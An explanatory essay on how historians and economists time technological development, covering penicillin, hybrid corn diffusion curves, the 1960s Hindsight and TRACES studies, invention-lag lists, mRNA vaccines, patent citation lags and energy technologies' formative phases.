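# How the speed of technological development is measured and compared across historical cases

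## What is timed, and from when to when

Economists study the speed of technological development because a new technology raises living standards only once people use it. Historians want to know whether technology developed faster in some periods than in others, and forecasters use past cases to estimate how long a new technology, such as artificial intelligence, may take to matter. All of them need dates for when a technology began and when it had arrived, and the choice of dates alone can change the measured time by a decade or more.

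The question "how fast did it develop?" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to four quantities:

- the lag from discovery or invention to sale, in years;
- the speed of diffusion, meaning how quickly the technology spreads among its possible users after it goes on sale;
- the rate at which performance improves, usually as a percentage per year;
- the delay before economic effects appear, such as higher output per worker.

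Early in the twentieth century, the economist Joseph Schumpeter similarly separated invention (new ideas), innovation (turning those ideas into marketable products) and diffusion (the spread of those products). Research budgets and policy debates mostly concern invention and innovation, but the economic benefits come only as a technology spreads, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists write for the public.

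### Milestones, and the case of penicillin

A milestone is a dated event that marks the start or end of a measurement. The usual milestones, in rough order, are the scientific discovery, the invention (the first working form of the technology), the first real use, commercialization (the first offer for sale or regular use), mass production, adoption by some fixed share of possible users, and saturation.

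Some start and end points are open to argument. *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, a Roots of Progress newsletter essay on the history of invention, counts a machine as an invention only if it is powerful, efficient and reliable enough to solve the whole problem. A machine that merely demonstrates a concept is a prototype. The essay starts the clock only when the invention was technically possible and somebody would pay for it. For example, navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s. The idea is simple, but sailors needed telescopes on board to read flags at a distance, so the delay is much shorter if it is counted from when they had them.

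The development of penicillin is unusually well dated, with most of the dates given in the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, returned from holiday on September 3, 1928 and noticed that a mold on one of his dishes had cleared the bacteria around it. He published in June 1929, mentioning treatment only in passing. The substance was unstable, and neither his assistants nor the other chemists who tried could purify it. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work in 1939 and protected mice with the drug in 1940. On February 12, 1941 they gave it to their first patient, a policeman, who improved within days but died after the supply ran out. American firms and government laboratories then worked on producing more of it, and had enough for a first American patient in March 1942. Pfizer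 opened a large-scale plant in Brooklyn on March 1, 1944. American pharmacies stocked the drug from March 15, 1945, and the British public could buy it on prescription from June 1, 1946.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming's observation, 1928 | First Oxford patient, 1941 | 12 years 5 months |
| Fleming's observation, 1928 | American pharmacies, 1945 | 16 years 6 months |
| Fleming's observation, 1928 | British public sale, 1946 | 17 years 9 months |
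| Oxford work begins, 1939 | American pharmacies, 1945 | about 6 years |
| First Oxford patient, 1941 | American pharmacies, 1945 | 4 years 1 month |
| First Oxford patient, 1941 | Large-scale plant, 1944 | 3 years |
| Large-scale plant, 1944 | American pharmacies, 1945 | 1 year |

The answers range from one year to almost eighteen, and none is a mistake, so people who agree on the facts can give opposite impressions of how fast penicillin was developed. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) stresses that purification and first clinical use took more than a decade. The US Department of Agriculture, whose laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, did much to raise the yields, counts from when people recognized the drug's value. Its *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics* calls the short time from then to mass availability one of penicillin's "true wonders".

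The long intervals include a good deal of idle time. Fleming sent his mold to anyone who asked for it, but Gaynes recounts that interest had waned by the early 1930s. A lag of twelve or seventeen years therefore reflects neglect as well as difficulty. The short intervals include wartime work, for which the War Production Board looked at more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them priority for construction materials. Both the long and short intervals may therefore be poor guides to the normal time for developing a drug.

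The end date of March 1945 is also questionable. The American government lifted its restrictions on supply that month, which was an administrative step rather than a technical one. By 1944 penicillin was already the main treatment for syphilis in the British and American armed forces, which surely counts as regular use. Sources also disagree about when the mouse experiment took place. Gaynes puts it in May 1939, while the American Chemical Society puts it in 1940, which fits better with the Oxford team's publication in August 1940.

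Penicillin improved extremely fast, regardless of how one judges the lag. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. The price of 100,000 units fell from twenty dollars in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, a drop of at least 200-fold in six years, or about 59 percent a year.

### The S-curve

Diffusion is harder to date than a first sale because it has no obvious last day. Researchers therefore plot the share of possible users who have the technology in each year. The typical path is an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near saturation. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

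Y = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here Y is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which the spread stops, t0 is the date when Y reaches half of K, and k sets the speed. Y grows by kY(1 − Y/K) per year, so growth is proportional both to current use and to the room left below the ceiling. One reason to expect roughly this shape is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, which brings in fewer new users once few non-users remain.

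The formula gives a convenient measure of speed, the time Y takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its saturation level K. When Y is a tenth of K, exp(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, so t is ln(9)/k years before the midpoint. By symmetry, Y reaches 90 percent of K the same number of years after the midpoint. The rise therefore takes 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k years. If k is 0.4 per year, the rise takes about 11 years.

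Most later work is modeled on *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), which measured the share of American corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed. This seed comes from crossing inbred lines and yields about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. Griliches fitted a logistic curve for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He plotted the data on graph paper that turns a logistic curve into a straight line, and varied the ceiling, K, until the line looked straight. He then estimated the growth rate, k, by least squares, using the observations between roughly 5 and 95 percent of the ceiling.

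A logistic curve never touches zero, so it has no natural starting point. Griliches therefore dated the start of hybrid corn's adoption in each area to when it reached 10 percent of its ceiling. He also used official yield tests to find the first year in which hybrids clearly beat ordinary corn in each area. The two methods put the areas in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), which makes the 10 percent cutoff less arbitrary than it might seem.

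Hybrid corn reached the 10 percent mark in Iowa in about 1936. The ceiling there was 100 percent of corn acreage and the logistic growth rate, k, was 1.02, which gives 4.3 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. In the raw figures, hybrids rose from 6 percent of Iowa's corn land in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. Alabama reached the 10 percent mark in about 1948. Its ceiling was 80 percent and its k was 0.51, so the same rise took 8.6 years. In Arkansas, where k was 0.41, it took 10.7 years.

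Griliches attributed Alabama's late start with hybrid corn, twelve years after Iowa's, mostly to a delay in supply. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and southern farmers had no satisfactory ones before the middle 1940s. Only the gentler slope of Alabama's adoption curve reflects how readily farmers took up the seed once they could get it. He traced much of the difference in slope to profit, since the same percentage gain in yield meant more bushels on good corn land.

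Hybrid corn also had a long history before any of these curves begin. The geneticist G. H. Shull suggested crossing pure inbred lines in 1908, Donald Jones found a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, and a little went on sale in Connecticut in 1920. Experiment-station hybrids didn't reach Corn Belt farmers in commercial quantities until 1933. Whether hybrid corn counts as a slow or a fast technology therefore depends on whether a historian times the 25 years from idea to commercial quantities or the roughly five years it took to take over Iowa.

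Griliches used the curve as a summary device, to be treated in the same spirit as an average. He later described time in it as "essentially exogenous", meaning that use rises because the years pass, whatever happens to the price or the product. The ceiling, K, can also move. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches expected it to change with better hybrids or a better market for corn. Nobody knows K while a technology is still young, which is a serious difficulty because the first few years of data may fit a low ceiling about as well as a high one.

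### Extent and intensity of use

A curve also depends on what its maker counts as use. Extent of use, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of possible users who use a technology at all. Intensity of use, or the intensive margin, is how much each adopter uses it.

The share of corn acreage planted with hybrids depends on both how many farmers grew them and how much of their corn land they used. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them, so the share of Iowa farmers who had tried them ran ahead of the share of acreage. If all farms are the same size and 60 percent of them grow hybrids on half their corn land, the extent of use (the share of farms growing any hybrids) is 60 percent, but the acreage share is only 30 percent. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by the World Intellectual Property Organization economists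 Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, presents the hybrid corn curve as an example of extent, which is a fair approximation for the late years and a poorer one for the early years. Counting farmers would have dated the arrival of hybrid corn earlier than counting acres.

The choice of measure also affects the shape of the curve. Fink and colleagues cite a 2008 finding by Diego Comin and coauthors that technology levels in a country do not typically follow a logistic path when the measure includes intensity of use. A likely reason is that a share of users cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas electricity per person can keep rising for a century. Economists who estimate adoption lags (the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country) from national data therefore fit a different curve.

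### Technologies missing from the sample

Even with good dates and a clear definition of use, the selection of technologies can still distort the comparison. Suppose that three technologies appear in each of the years 1900, 1950 and 2000. In each group, one takes 10 years to reach wide use, one takes 30 and one takes 60. An observer in 2026 averages the lags of all the technologies that have reached wide use.

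| Year of appearance | Years in which the three reach wide use | Mean lag an observer finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1910, 1930, 1960 | 33 years |
| 1950 | 1960, 1980, 2010 | 33 years |
| 2000 | 2010, 2030, 2060 | 10 years |

The speed of development has not changed, but it appears to have tripled because the average excludes slow technologies from 2000 that are still being developed. This truncation bias would also have misled an observer in 1975, who would have found a mean development time of 33 years for technologies from 1900 and 10 years for those from 1950.

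An observer who knows about the unfinished cases can correct for this by comparing the groups over the same length of time. Every group in the table has had at least 26 years. In each group, one technology in three reached wide use within 26 years of appearing, so the apparent acceleration disappears. A statistician would do much the same by recording the two missing technologies as "more than 26 years" instead of dropping them.

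If each group also included a fourth technology that never spread, the averages would stay the same, because that technology would have no lag to include. But 33 years would then be the mean lag of only the technologies that spread, and a poor forecast for a new one that might not. Waiting longer does not correct this selection on success, although it eventually corrects truncation.

The historian David Edgerton makes this complaint about his own field in *The Shock of the Old*, arguing that there is no history of invention, only histories of how people invented some of the technologies that later succeeded. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, likewise finds that historians have concentrated on success and paid too little attention to failure, which he considers a normal part of how technologies develop. In an interview with *strategy+business*, Edgerton said that most inventions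 fail and gave Concorde as an example of economic failure. Concorde flew, so a list of inventions that worked would include it. Nobody has a count of the failures. The closest substitute is the patent record. Edgerton says that owners have kept 10 percent of patents or fewer in force for the full term, but many inventions never had a patent and many patents never led to a product.

Edgerton also distrusts any claim that invention as a whole is getting faster or slower, because no measure exists that could settle the question. American residents received between about 30,000 and 50,000 patents a year from 1910 to 1990, while spending on research and development grew enormously. That could mean that inventions had become more expensive, or only that patents are a bad way to count them. He suggests that the past looks more inventive than the present, and points to the two decades from 1890 to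 1910, which produced X-rays, the motor car, flight, cinema and radio. The list is strong, but it includes only technologies that succeeded, and he drew it up with a century of hindsight, which he did not yet have for the inventions of the 1990s.

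## From research to finished product: the studies of the 1960s and the mRNA vaccines

Every product builds on a chain of earlier work, so anyone who times the path from research to product must choose how far back to look. In the 1960s two American government agencies traced finished products to their origins. They went back to different points and disagreed about how much the products owed to basic research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve a particular practical problem.

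### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what it had gained. Its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering studied the question in *Project Hindsight* (1969). Teams made up mostly of government scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Where possible, they compared each one with an older system that did roughly the same job.

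Each team started from a finished weapon and looked for components, materials or techniques that the older system had lacked. It asked the engineers who had used a new idea where they had found it, then asked the people they named, and so on until it reached the originator. Each step counted as an "event", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

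The team went back only about 20 years. If the older system had used a cruder form of a technology, they traced that technology no further back than the older system's development. They traced other technologies back to about 1945 and some science to 1935. Within these limits, 91 percent of the events were in technology and 9 percent were in science.

Chalmers Sherwin, a former Pentagon research official, and Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, published a summary in *Science* in 1967. *Project Hindsight* attributed the better performance or lower cost of the new weapons to many small advances working together, only about 10 percent of which existed when engineers designed the older systems. Undirected science, which researchers pursue without a practical problem in view, accounted for just 0.3 percent of the 710 events, or about two.

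The project also estimated that basic research aimed at an assigned problem appeared in weapons about nine years after its conception, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more. But a search that stops after 20 years will miss most lags longer than that, so the low count for undirected science partly reflects the cutoff. Sherwin and Isenson accepted this. They wrote that even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to be used in a weapon, and that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

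Research also continued well after work on the product began. About 41 percent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 percent of those behind Minuteman II, came after engineering development had started. Officials had approved Lance on the assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. Some of the research happened only because engineers ran into problems while building the product, so a single lag from research to product is hard to define.

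The percentages also depend on how the teams counted. They gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a method of welding aluminum. Isenson defended this by arguing that a missile's guidance computer would have gained little from transistors if its capacitors and power supplies had stayed large and heavy. This shows that the other advances were necessary, but not that they were equally important. The count also leaves out the many other products that the transistor made possible.

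### TRACES and the longer view

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research and so had an interest in the matter, commissioned a research institute in Chicago to trace five innovations, mostly civilian. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

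The researchers divided about 340 events into three kinds. About 70 percent were "nonmission" research, done for knowledge without special regard for its application. Another 20 percent were research aimed at a particular application, and 10 percent were development. Some events dated from the 1850s. For ferrites, the researchers traced the history from crystal chemistry in 1895, through work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetism, to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Nonmission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation, just outside the period that Hindsight mostly covered.

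The dates in TRACES allow a rough test of whether the longer period explains the disagreement. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 percent of the nonmission events and 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones had already happened. If the researchers had ignored these earlier events, 21 of the 70 nonmission events in every 100 would remain, along with about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones. If all 10 development events fell within the last 20 years, nonmission research would make up 21 of the remaining 43 events, or just under half.

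So a shorter period reduces the share of basic research from 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is still far above Hindsight's 0.3 percent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from three other choices:

- Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and the old one lacked. Knowledge that both relied on, such as the theory of electricity, dropped out of the comparison. TRACES had no older product to subtract.
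- Hindsight mainly studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, whereas TRACES studied products that were new in kind and so more likely to need new science.
- The two projects had different rules for classifying research. In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation, and had a good deal of discretion over whether research had an application in view.

Both findings can therefore be right. An engineer improving a missile in 1960 mostly used recent technology developed for the purpose, and that technology rested on science that was decades old. The Pentagon made the same point in the summary of its report, where it doubted that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

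The dispute was also about budgets, and some authors still take sides. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, describes the Pentagon's work as an attempt at objective analysis and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it. The criticism of TRACES is partly fair, since five chosen successes can't represent innovation in general. But Hindsight's 20 systems were not a random sample either, and government employees did most of the tracing for a department that was defending its own research budget. Neither project included products that failed, so neither could estimate how often research leads to a product.

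### Lists of inventions and the claim that the lag was shrinking

A simpler method is to measure the time between two dates for each of many inventions. The economist John Enos did this in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962). He measured from the earliest conception of the product in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial use or sale. The oil-refining processes he studied took about 11 years on average. The 35 other inventions he listed for comparison, ranging from the steam engine to the long-playing record, averaged 13.6 years.

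The typical lag is shorter than that average, with a median of only 8 years. Three inventions with very early starting dates raise the mean by more than four years: the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyrocompass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53). The lamp's lag is counted from 1859, with a glowing tube that was a laboratory demonstration rather than a product. The zipper's lag is 27 years because Enos counted from 1891, when Whitcomb Judson devised a fastener that tended to burst open. Counting from Gideon Sundback's reliable version of 1913 would make the lag five years.

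The choice of end date also changes the measured time. Enos gave xerography, the process behind the photocopier, 13 years, from 1937 to 1950. *Interactions of Science and Technology in the Innovative Process* (1973), a later study by the Battelle laboratories for the National Science Foundation, gives it 22 years, from 1937 to 1959, ending with the first copier that sold widely. The average for the ten innovations Battelle studied was 19.2 years.

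In 1966 Frank Lynn reported to a presidential commission on automation that the lag between basic discovery and finished product was shrinking. He had studied 20 major innovations and split each lag into two stages. The first, "incubation", ran from the basic discovery until someone recognized its commercial potential and began to develop it. The second, commercial development, ended when the product went on sale.

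| Lynn's period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Almost all of the fall is in incubation, whose starting date, the "basic discovery", is the easiest to dispute. Commercial development, which has firmer dates, hardly changed. The twenty innovations are also split across three periods, with about seven in each, so a single case like the fluorescent lamp could move an average by ten years.

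The fall could also come from truncation bias, if slow innovations are missing from the last group. This depends on whether Lynn grouped innovations by date of discovery or date of sale. If he used discovery dates, nothing in the last group could have a lag of more than about 20 years, and the total was bound to fall. The averages suggest, but don't prove, that he used a later date. For discoveries made after 1945 to average 14 years and still reach the market by 1964, nearly all of them would have to date from the first few years after the war, which would be an odd sample. If Lynn did sort by date of sale, truncation doesn't explain his result, and the weak points are the discovery dates and the small numbers.

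Enos's list gives both dates for every invention, so it can show how much the sorting matters. The next table leaves out five inventions from before 1850 and gives the number of cases in brackets.

| Period | Mean lag, sorted by invention | Mean lag, sorted by first sale | Sorted by invention, without lags over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1899 | 33 years (8) | 8 years (1) | 7 years (3) |
| 1900–1919 | 11 years (6) | 18 years (8) | 9 years (5) |
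| 1920–1939 | 8 years (13) | 16 years (9) | 8 years (13) |
| 1940–1953 | 6 years (3) | 13 years (12) | 6 years (3) |

When the inventions are sorted by date of invention, the average lag between invention and first sale falls by four-fifths. But the list was published in 1962, so it could not include an invention from 1930 with a lag of 53 years. When long lags are excluded from every period, most of the fall disappears. When the inventions are sorted by date of first sale, the lag declines more gently after 1900, but this result depends heavily on the fluorescent lamp. Without it, the average for 1920–1939 would be 8 years instead of 16.

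None of this proves that the lag stayed constant. The inventions of the 1930s may have included fewer slow ones. The list can't show whether they did, because it omits inventions that were still unsold in 1962.

John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman also doubted that inventions were reaching the market ever faster. Their book *The Sources of Invention*, published in 1958 and enlarged in 1969, contains histories of some 60 inventions, and Enos took many of his dates from it. Few of these inventions have a single undisputed date of origin, which is a good reason for caution about lags.

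### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical researchers often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. The usual source is Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), which estimated that it took 17 years for 14 percent of original research to benefit patient care.

Balas and Boren calculated the 17 years by adding together the average lengths of successive stages from separate studies, rather than by following a set of discoveries over that time. Writing up and publishing a result took a little over a year. The result then took at least six more years to reach reviews, guidelines and textbooks, and use of the treatment took about nine more to reach 50 percent. Much of the 17 years is therefore the time an available treatment took to spread, not the time needed to create it. The count starts from a finished piece of research,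 so it leaves out the years of laboratory work before that.

Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed this literature in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (2011). They found 23 papers that quantified some part of the lag in health research, but could compare few of them because the papers measured different things between different points. Some started from a discovery, others from a grant or a publication, and the endpoint might be a drug approval, a guideline or routine use. Several estimates were near 17 years, but they covered different intervals, so the agreement is largely a coincidence. Morris and her colleagues concluded that researchers needed to agree on definitions before anyone could use the numbers to shorten the delay.

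*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, provides one of the more careful estimates. They took treatments that had been the subject of very highly cited clinical studies and measured the time from the first description of each treatment to its highly cited study. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years. With a spread that wide, even a well-defined average is a poor guide to how long the next treatment will take. The sample also excludes the many treatments that never became the subject of such a study.

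### The mRNA vaccines

The messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against Covid-19 are among the fastest medical developments on record or among the slower ones, depending on the starting point used. Messenger RNA is the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of a cell that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for a harmless piece of a virus. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

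Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. The American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16. Britain authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech on December 2, 326 days after the sequence appeared.

The earlier research took much longer. Two groups of biologists reported the discovery of mRNA in 1961. In 1978 researchers used fatty particles to carry it into cells, and by 1984 others could make mRNA efficiently in the laboratory. In 1990 a team at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the mice made the protein it coded for.

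mRNA still broke down quickly and could set off a damaging immune reaction before it did its job. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that replacing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduced the reaction. Other scientists worked on tiny fat droplets, called lipid nanoparticles, to protect RNA on its way into cells. American regulators approved the first drug that used them for this purpose in 2018. In 2017, a third group, studying the related MERS virus, published a way to hold the spike on a coronavirus's surface in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

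| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of mRNA, 1961 | British authorization, December 2020 | about 59 years |
| Injection into mice, 1990 | British authorization, December 2020 | about 30 years |
| Karikó and Weissman's modification, 2005 | British authorization, December 2020 | about 15 years |
| Virus sequence, January 2020 | British authorization, December 2020 | under 11 months |
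| Virus sequence, January 2020 | Full American approval, August 2021 | about 19 months |
| First volunteer, March 2020 | British authorization, December 2020 | under 9 months |

Hindsight's rules would start the history of the mRNA vaccines around 2000. That history would include the 2005 modification and the recent work on lipid nanoparticles and the stabilized spike, and nearly all of it would count as research with a medical purpose. The rules of TRACES would extend the history back to 1961 and earlier, adding research by biologists who simply wanted to know how genes work.

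It took 11 months to make one more product with a method that was nearly ready, and 59 years to create the method. Someone planning for the next pandemic needs the 11-month figure, provided the method suits the new virus. The 59-year figure is more relevant to a forecaster asking how long a laboratory discovery takes to become a medicine, although it includes long periods when few people worked on mRNA. Karikó struggled to win grants for her research throughout the 1990s.

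The conditions of 2020 were also exceptional. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined results as they arrived. The pandemic also shortened the trials. A vaccine trial can end only when enough participants have caught the disease to compare the groups, and infections were so common that the main Pfizer trial, which began in late July, had 170 cases by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group. With a rarer disease, the same trial might have taken years.

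People often compare the Covid vaccines with the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years from the collection of the virus to a license. The strictly comparable figure for Covid is the 19 months to full approval, since the December 2020 decision was an emergency authorization, and this is still less than half the time the mumps vaccine took. But the comparison uses the fastest vaccines of 2020. The German company CureVac began work on its own mRNA vaccine at about the same time, found it to be only 48 percent effective, and withdrew it in 2021, so it does not appear in lists of development times.

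### Patent citations as a substitute for tracing by hand

Tracing products by hand is slow, and the people doing it have to decide what matters. Patents offer a more systematic record. They list earlier patents and often scientific articles, so a computer can measure the time between an article's publication and the first patent to cite it, using the same rule for millions of articles.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones applied this idea to 4.8 million American patents and 32 million articles in *The Dual Frontier* (2017). They measured distance in citations. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away from patented technology. An article that the first article cites, but that no patent cites directly, is two steps away, and so on. They could trace 61 percent of the patents back to an article, and 80 percent of the articles with at least one citation forward to a patent.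 The shortest chain between a connected article or patent and the other type of document was typically two to four steps long.

This helps explain the argument of the 1960s, because counting only direct links reveals far less science behind technology than following the whole chain. But the longer the chain, the weaker the evidence that an early article contributed to the invention. An article four steps back may have been essential, or it may simply come from the same field.

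Scientific articles take 10 years on average to receive their first citation from a patent, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. Patents receive their first citation from another patent much sooner. The 10-year average is close to the nine years that Hindsight found for directed basic research, but Hindsight's interval ended in a weapon, while a patent may come long before a product.

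Patents are now cited sooner by other patents. According to WIPO, the wait for a patent's first citation from abroad has halved in 50 years in every field of technology. In 1988, foreign citations took 12 percent longer to appear than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared. These figures could exaggerate the speedup if recent patents had less time to collect citations than older ones, because later citations would be missed. The averages also leave out articles and patents that are never cited.

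A citation is weak evidence that an inventor used the earlier work. Applicants in the United States must disclose earlier work that bears on whether they deserve a patent, but their lawyers may add references the inventor never read, and patent examiners add others. A citation also does not show whether anyone made or sold the invention. Genetically modified crops, for example, take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO, and a patent is only one step in that process.

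Some influences leave no citation. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science mostly reached engineers through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, and few inventors cite a textbook for a law of physics they learned as students. Hindsight's teams also found that ideas often spread through personal contact between scientists and engineers. Some important inventions were also never patented. Florey and Chain didn't patent penicillin, so a computer search could find the link from Fleming's 1929 article to the drug only in other people's patents on how to manufacture it.

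## Energy technologies: from first prototype to a share of the market

Governments have set dates for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, so energy researchers want to know whether a technology now in the laboratory could spread in time to help. The most careful researchers list several possible milestones, look up when each technology in their sample reached them, and explain which milestones they prefer.

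### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, timed the early years in which a technology becomes ready for mass use. In this "formative phase", firms try out competing designs while suppliers, regulations and demand develop around the product. Bento and Wilson considered three starting points:

- the first significant prototype or demonstration;
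- the first use outside the laboratory;
- the first product that led to a continuing series instead of remaining a one-off.

They also considered five kinds of end point:

- total production reaches 10 percent of its eventual level, in units or in capacity;
- the size of a single unit, such as a power plant, reaches 10 percent of its eventual maximum;
- the number of manufacturers peaks, or falls sharply from its peak;
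- costs have their steepest yearly fall;
- 2.5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology.

Their preferred measure runs from the first continuing series to adoption by 2.5 percent of potential users, the group that the sociologist Everett Rogers called "innovators". They chose these two milestones because they fit existing theories of innovation, could be dated for nearly every technology, and agreed well with the alternatives.

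For cars, the series began with Benz's car in 1888. Adoption reached 2.5 percent of the potential market, measured by the number of American households, in 1911, which gives a formative phase of 23 years. The phase lasts 82 years if it is counted from the earliest possible start, a steam vehicle of 1873, to the latest possible end, 1955, when the total engine capacity produced reached 10 percent of its eventual level.

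Bento and Wilson did this for sixteen technologies, usually in the country or region where each was first sold. These are some of their results:

| Technology | Preferred estimate | Longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 85 years | 168 years |
| Electric bicycles | 35 years | 114 years |
| Cars | 23 years | 82 years |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 20 years | 27 years |
| Wind power | 15 years | 115 years |
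| Nuclear power | 13 years | 22 years |
| Jet aircraft | 7 years | 40 years |
| Mean of all sixteen | 22 years | 75 years |

Without the steam engine, the mean of 22 years would be 18. The mean also depends heavily on the start and end milestones, which can be changed one at a time using the dates Bento and Wilson published. For the twelve technologies with dates for both the first prototype and the first series, starting from the prototype raises the mean from 24 to 52 years. For the fifteen with dates for both 2.5 percent adoption and 10 percent of eventual units, ending at the 10 percent mark raises the mean from 23 to 45 years.

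Bento and Wilson defended their choice partly by showing that their preferred dates correlate closely with the average of the others (0.93 for the starting points and 0.95 for the end points). These correlations are weaker support than they appear, because the technologies span almost three centuries and any two sets of dates will correlate strongly even if they often differ by decades. Wind power, for example, had its first prototype in 1887 and its first practical use in 1891, but its first continuing series in Denmark only in 1977.

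The preferred estimates show no clear trend toward shorter formative phases in recent technologies, contrary to what Lynn reported to the automation commission in 1966. But sixteen technologies are too few to rule out a modest speedup. All sixteen also reached a mass market, and Bento and Wilson themselves called for a study of technologies that failed to do so.

### Testing explanations for the length

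Bento and Wilson then compared groups of technologies to see what might explain the differences. They expected a shorter formative phase for "ready substitutes", technologies that can use existing infrastructure and don't require people to change their habits. Wind turbines, for example, could feed existing electricity grids. The formative phase averaged 17 years for the five ready substitutes and 31 years for the six technologies that were furthest from being substitutes.

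The steam engine accounts for most of that gap, since the other five technologies in its group average about 20 years. Bento and Wilson also assigned technologies to the groups by their own judgment and described the results as indicative only.

Other factors explained the length of the formative phase less well. The average phase was almost the same for technologies with large and small units (22 and 24 years), and neither initial cost nor equipment lifetime made a clear difference. Technologies whose units grew most in size had shorter formative phases, the opposite of what Bento and Wilson expected.

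Because their sample was so small, Bento and Wilson accepted a difference as significant at the 80 percent confidence level instead of the usual 95 percent. At that level, about two in every ten comparisons would pass by chance alone. Five of their ten comparisons passed, two of them in the unexpected direction.

Nuclear power, jet aircraft and catalytic cracking (a way of refining oil) had some of the shortest formative phases despite their size and complexity. Bento and Wilson attribute this to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their patents. The choice of starting point also makes the phases look shorter. The measured phase for nuclear power starts in 1954, with a Soviet power plant, so it leaves out the wartime work on reactors for the atomic bomb. For jets it starts in 1952, thirteen years after the first jet flight. The war may have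 shortened these phases partly because the difficult work took place before they began.

### From invention to widespread use

*A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies*, from the publicly funded UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), looked at a longer interval. British politicians were arguing over whether to spend less on subsidies for wind and solar power and more on research into new technologies, and the review examined how long such technologies would take to mature.

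Robert Gross, who led the 2015 review, presented its results in *Innovation in energy*. The review covered 14 innovations, including consumer products such as the video recorder. Electricity generation technologies took an average of 50 years to go from invention to widespread commercialization, and the other innovations took an average of 32 years, which implies an overall mean of about 37 years.

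The published version, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), covers 13 innovations and gives a median of 32 years from invention to widespread use. Invention means the first laboratory test of a working device. Use is widespread when the number of products in use, or installed capacity for power generation, has reached 20 percent of its peak.

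| Innovation and market | Invention | Market entry | Widespread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD televisions, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 years |
| Cash machines, Britain | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 years |
| Mobile phones, United States | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 years |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 years |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 years |
| Efficient gas turbines, Britain | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 years |
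| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 years |
| Cars, United States | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 years |

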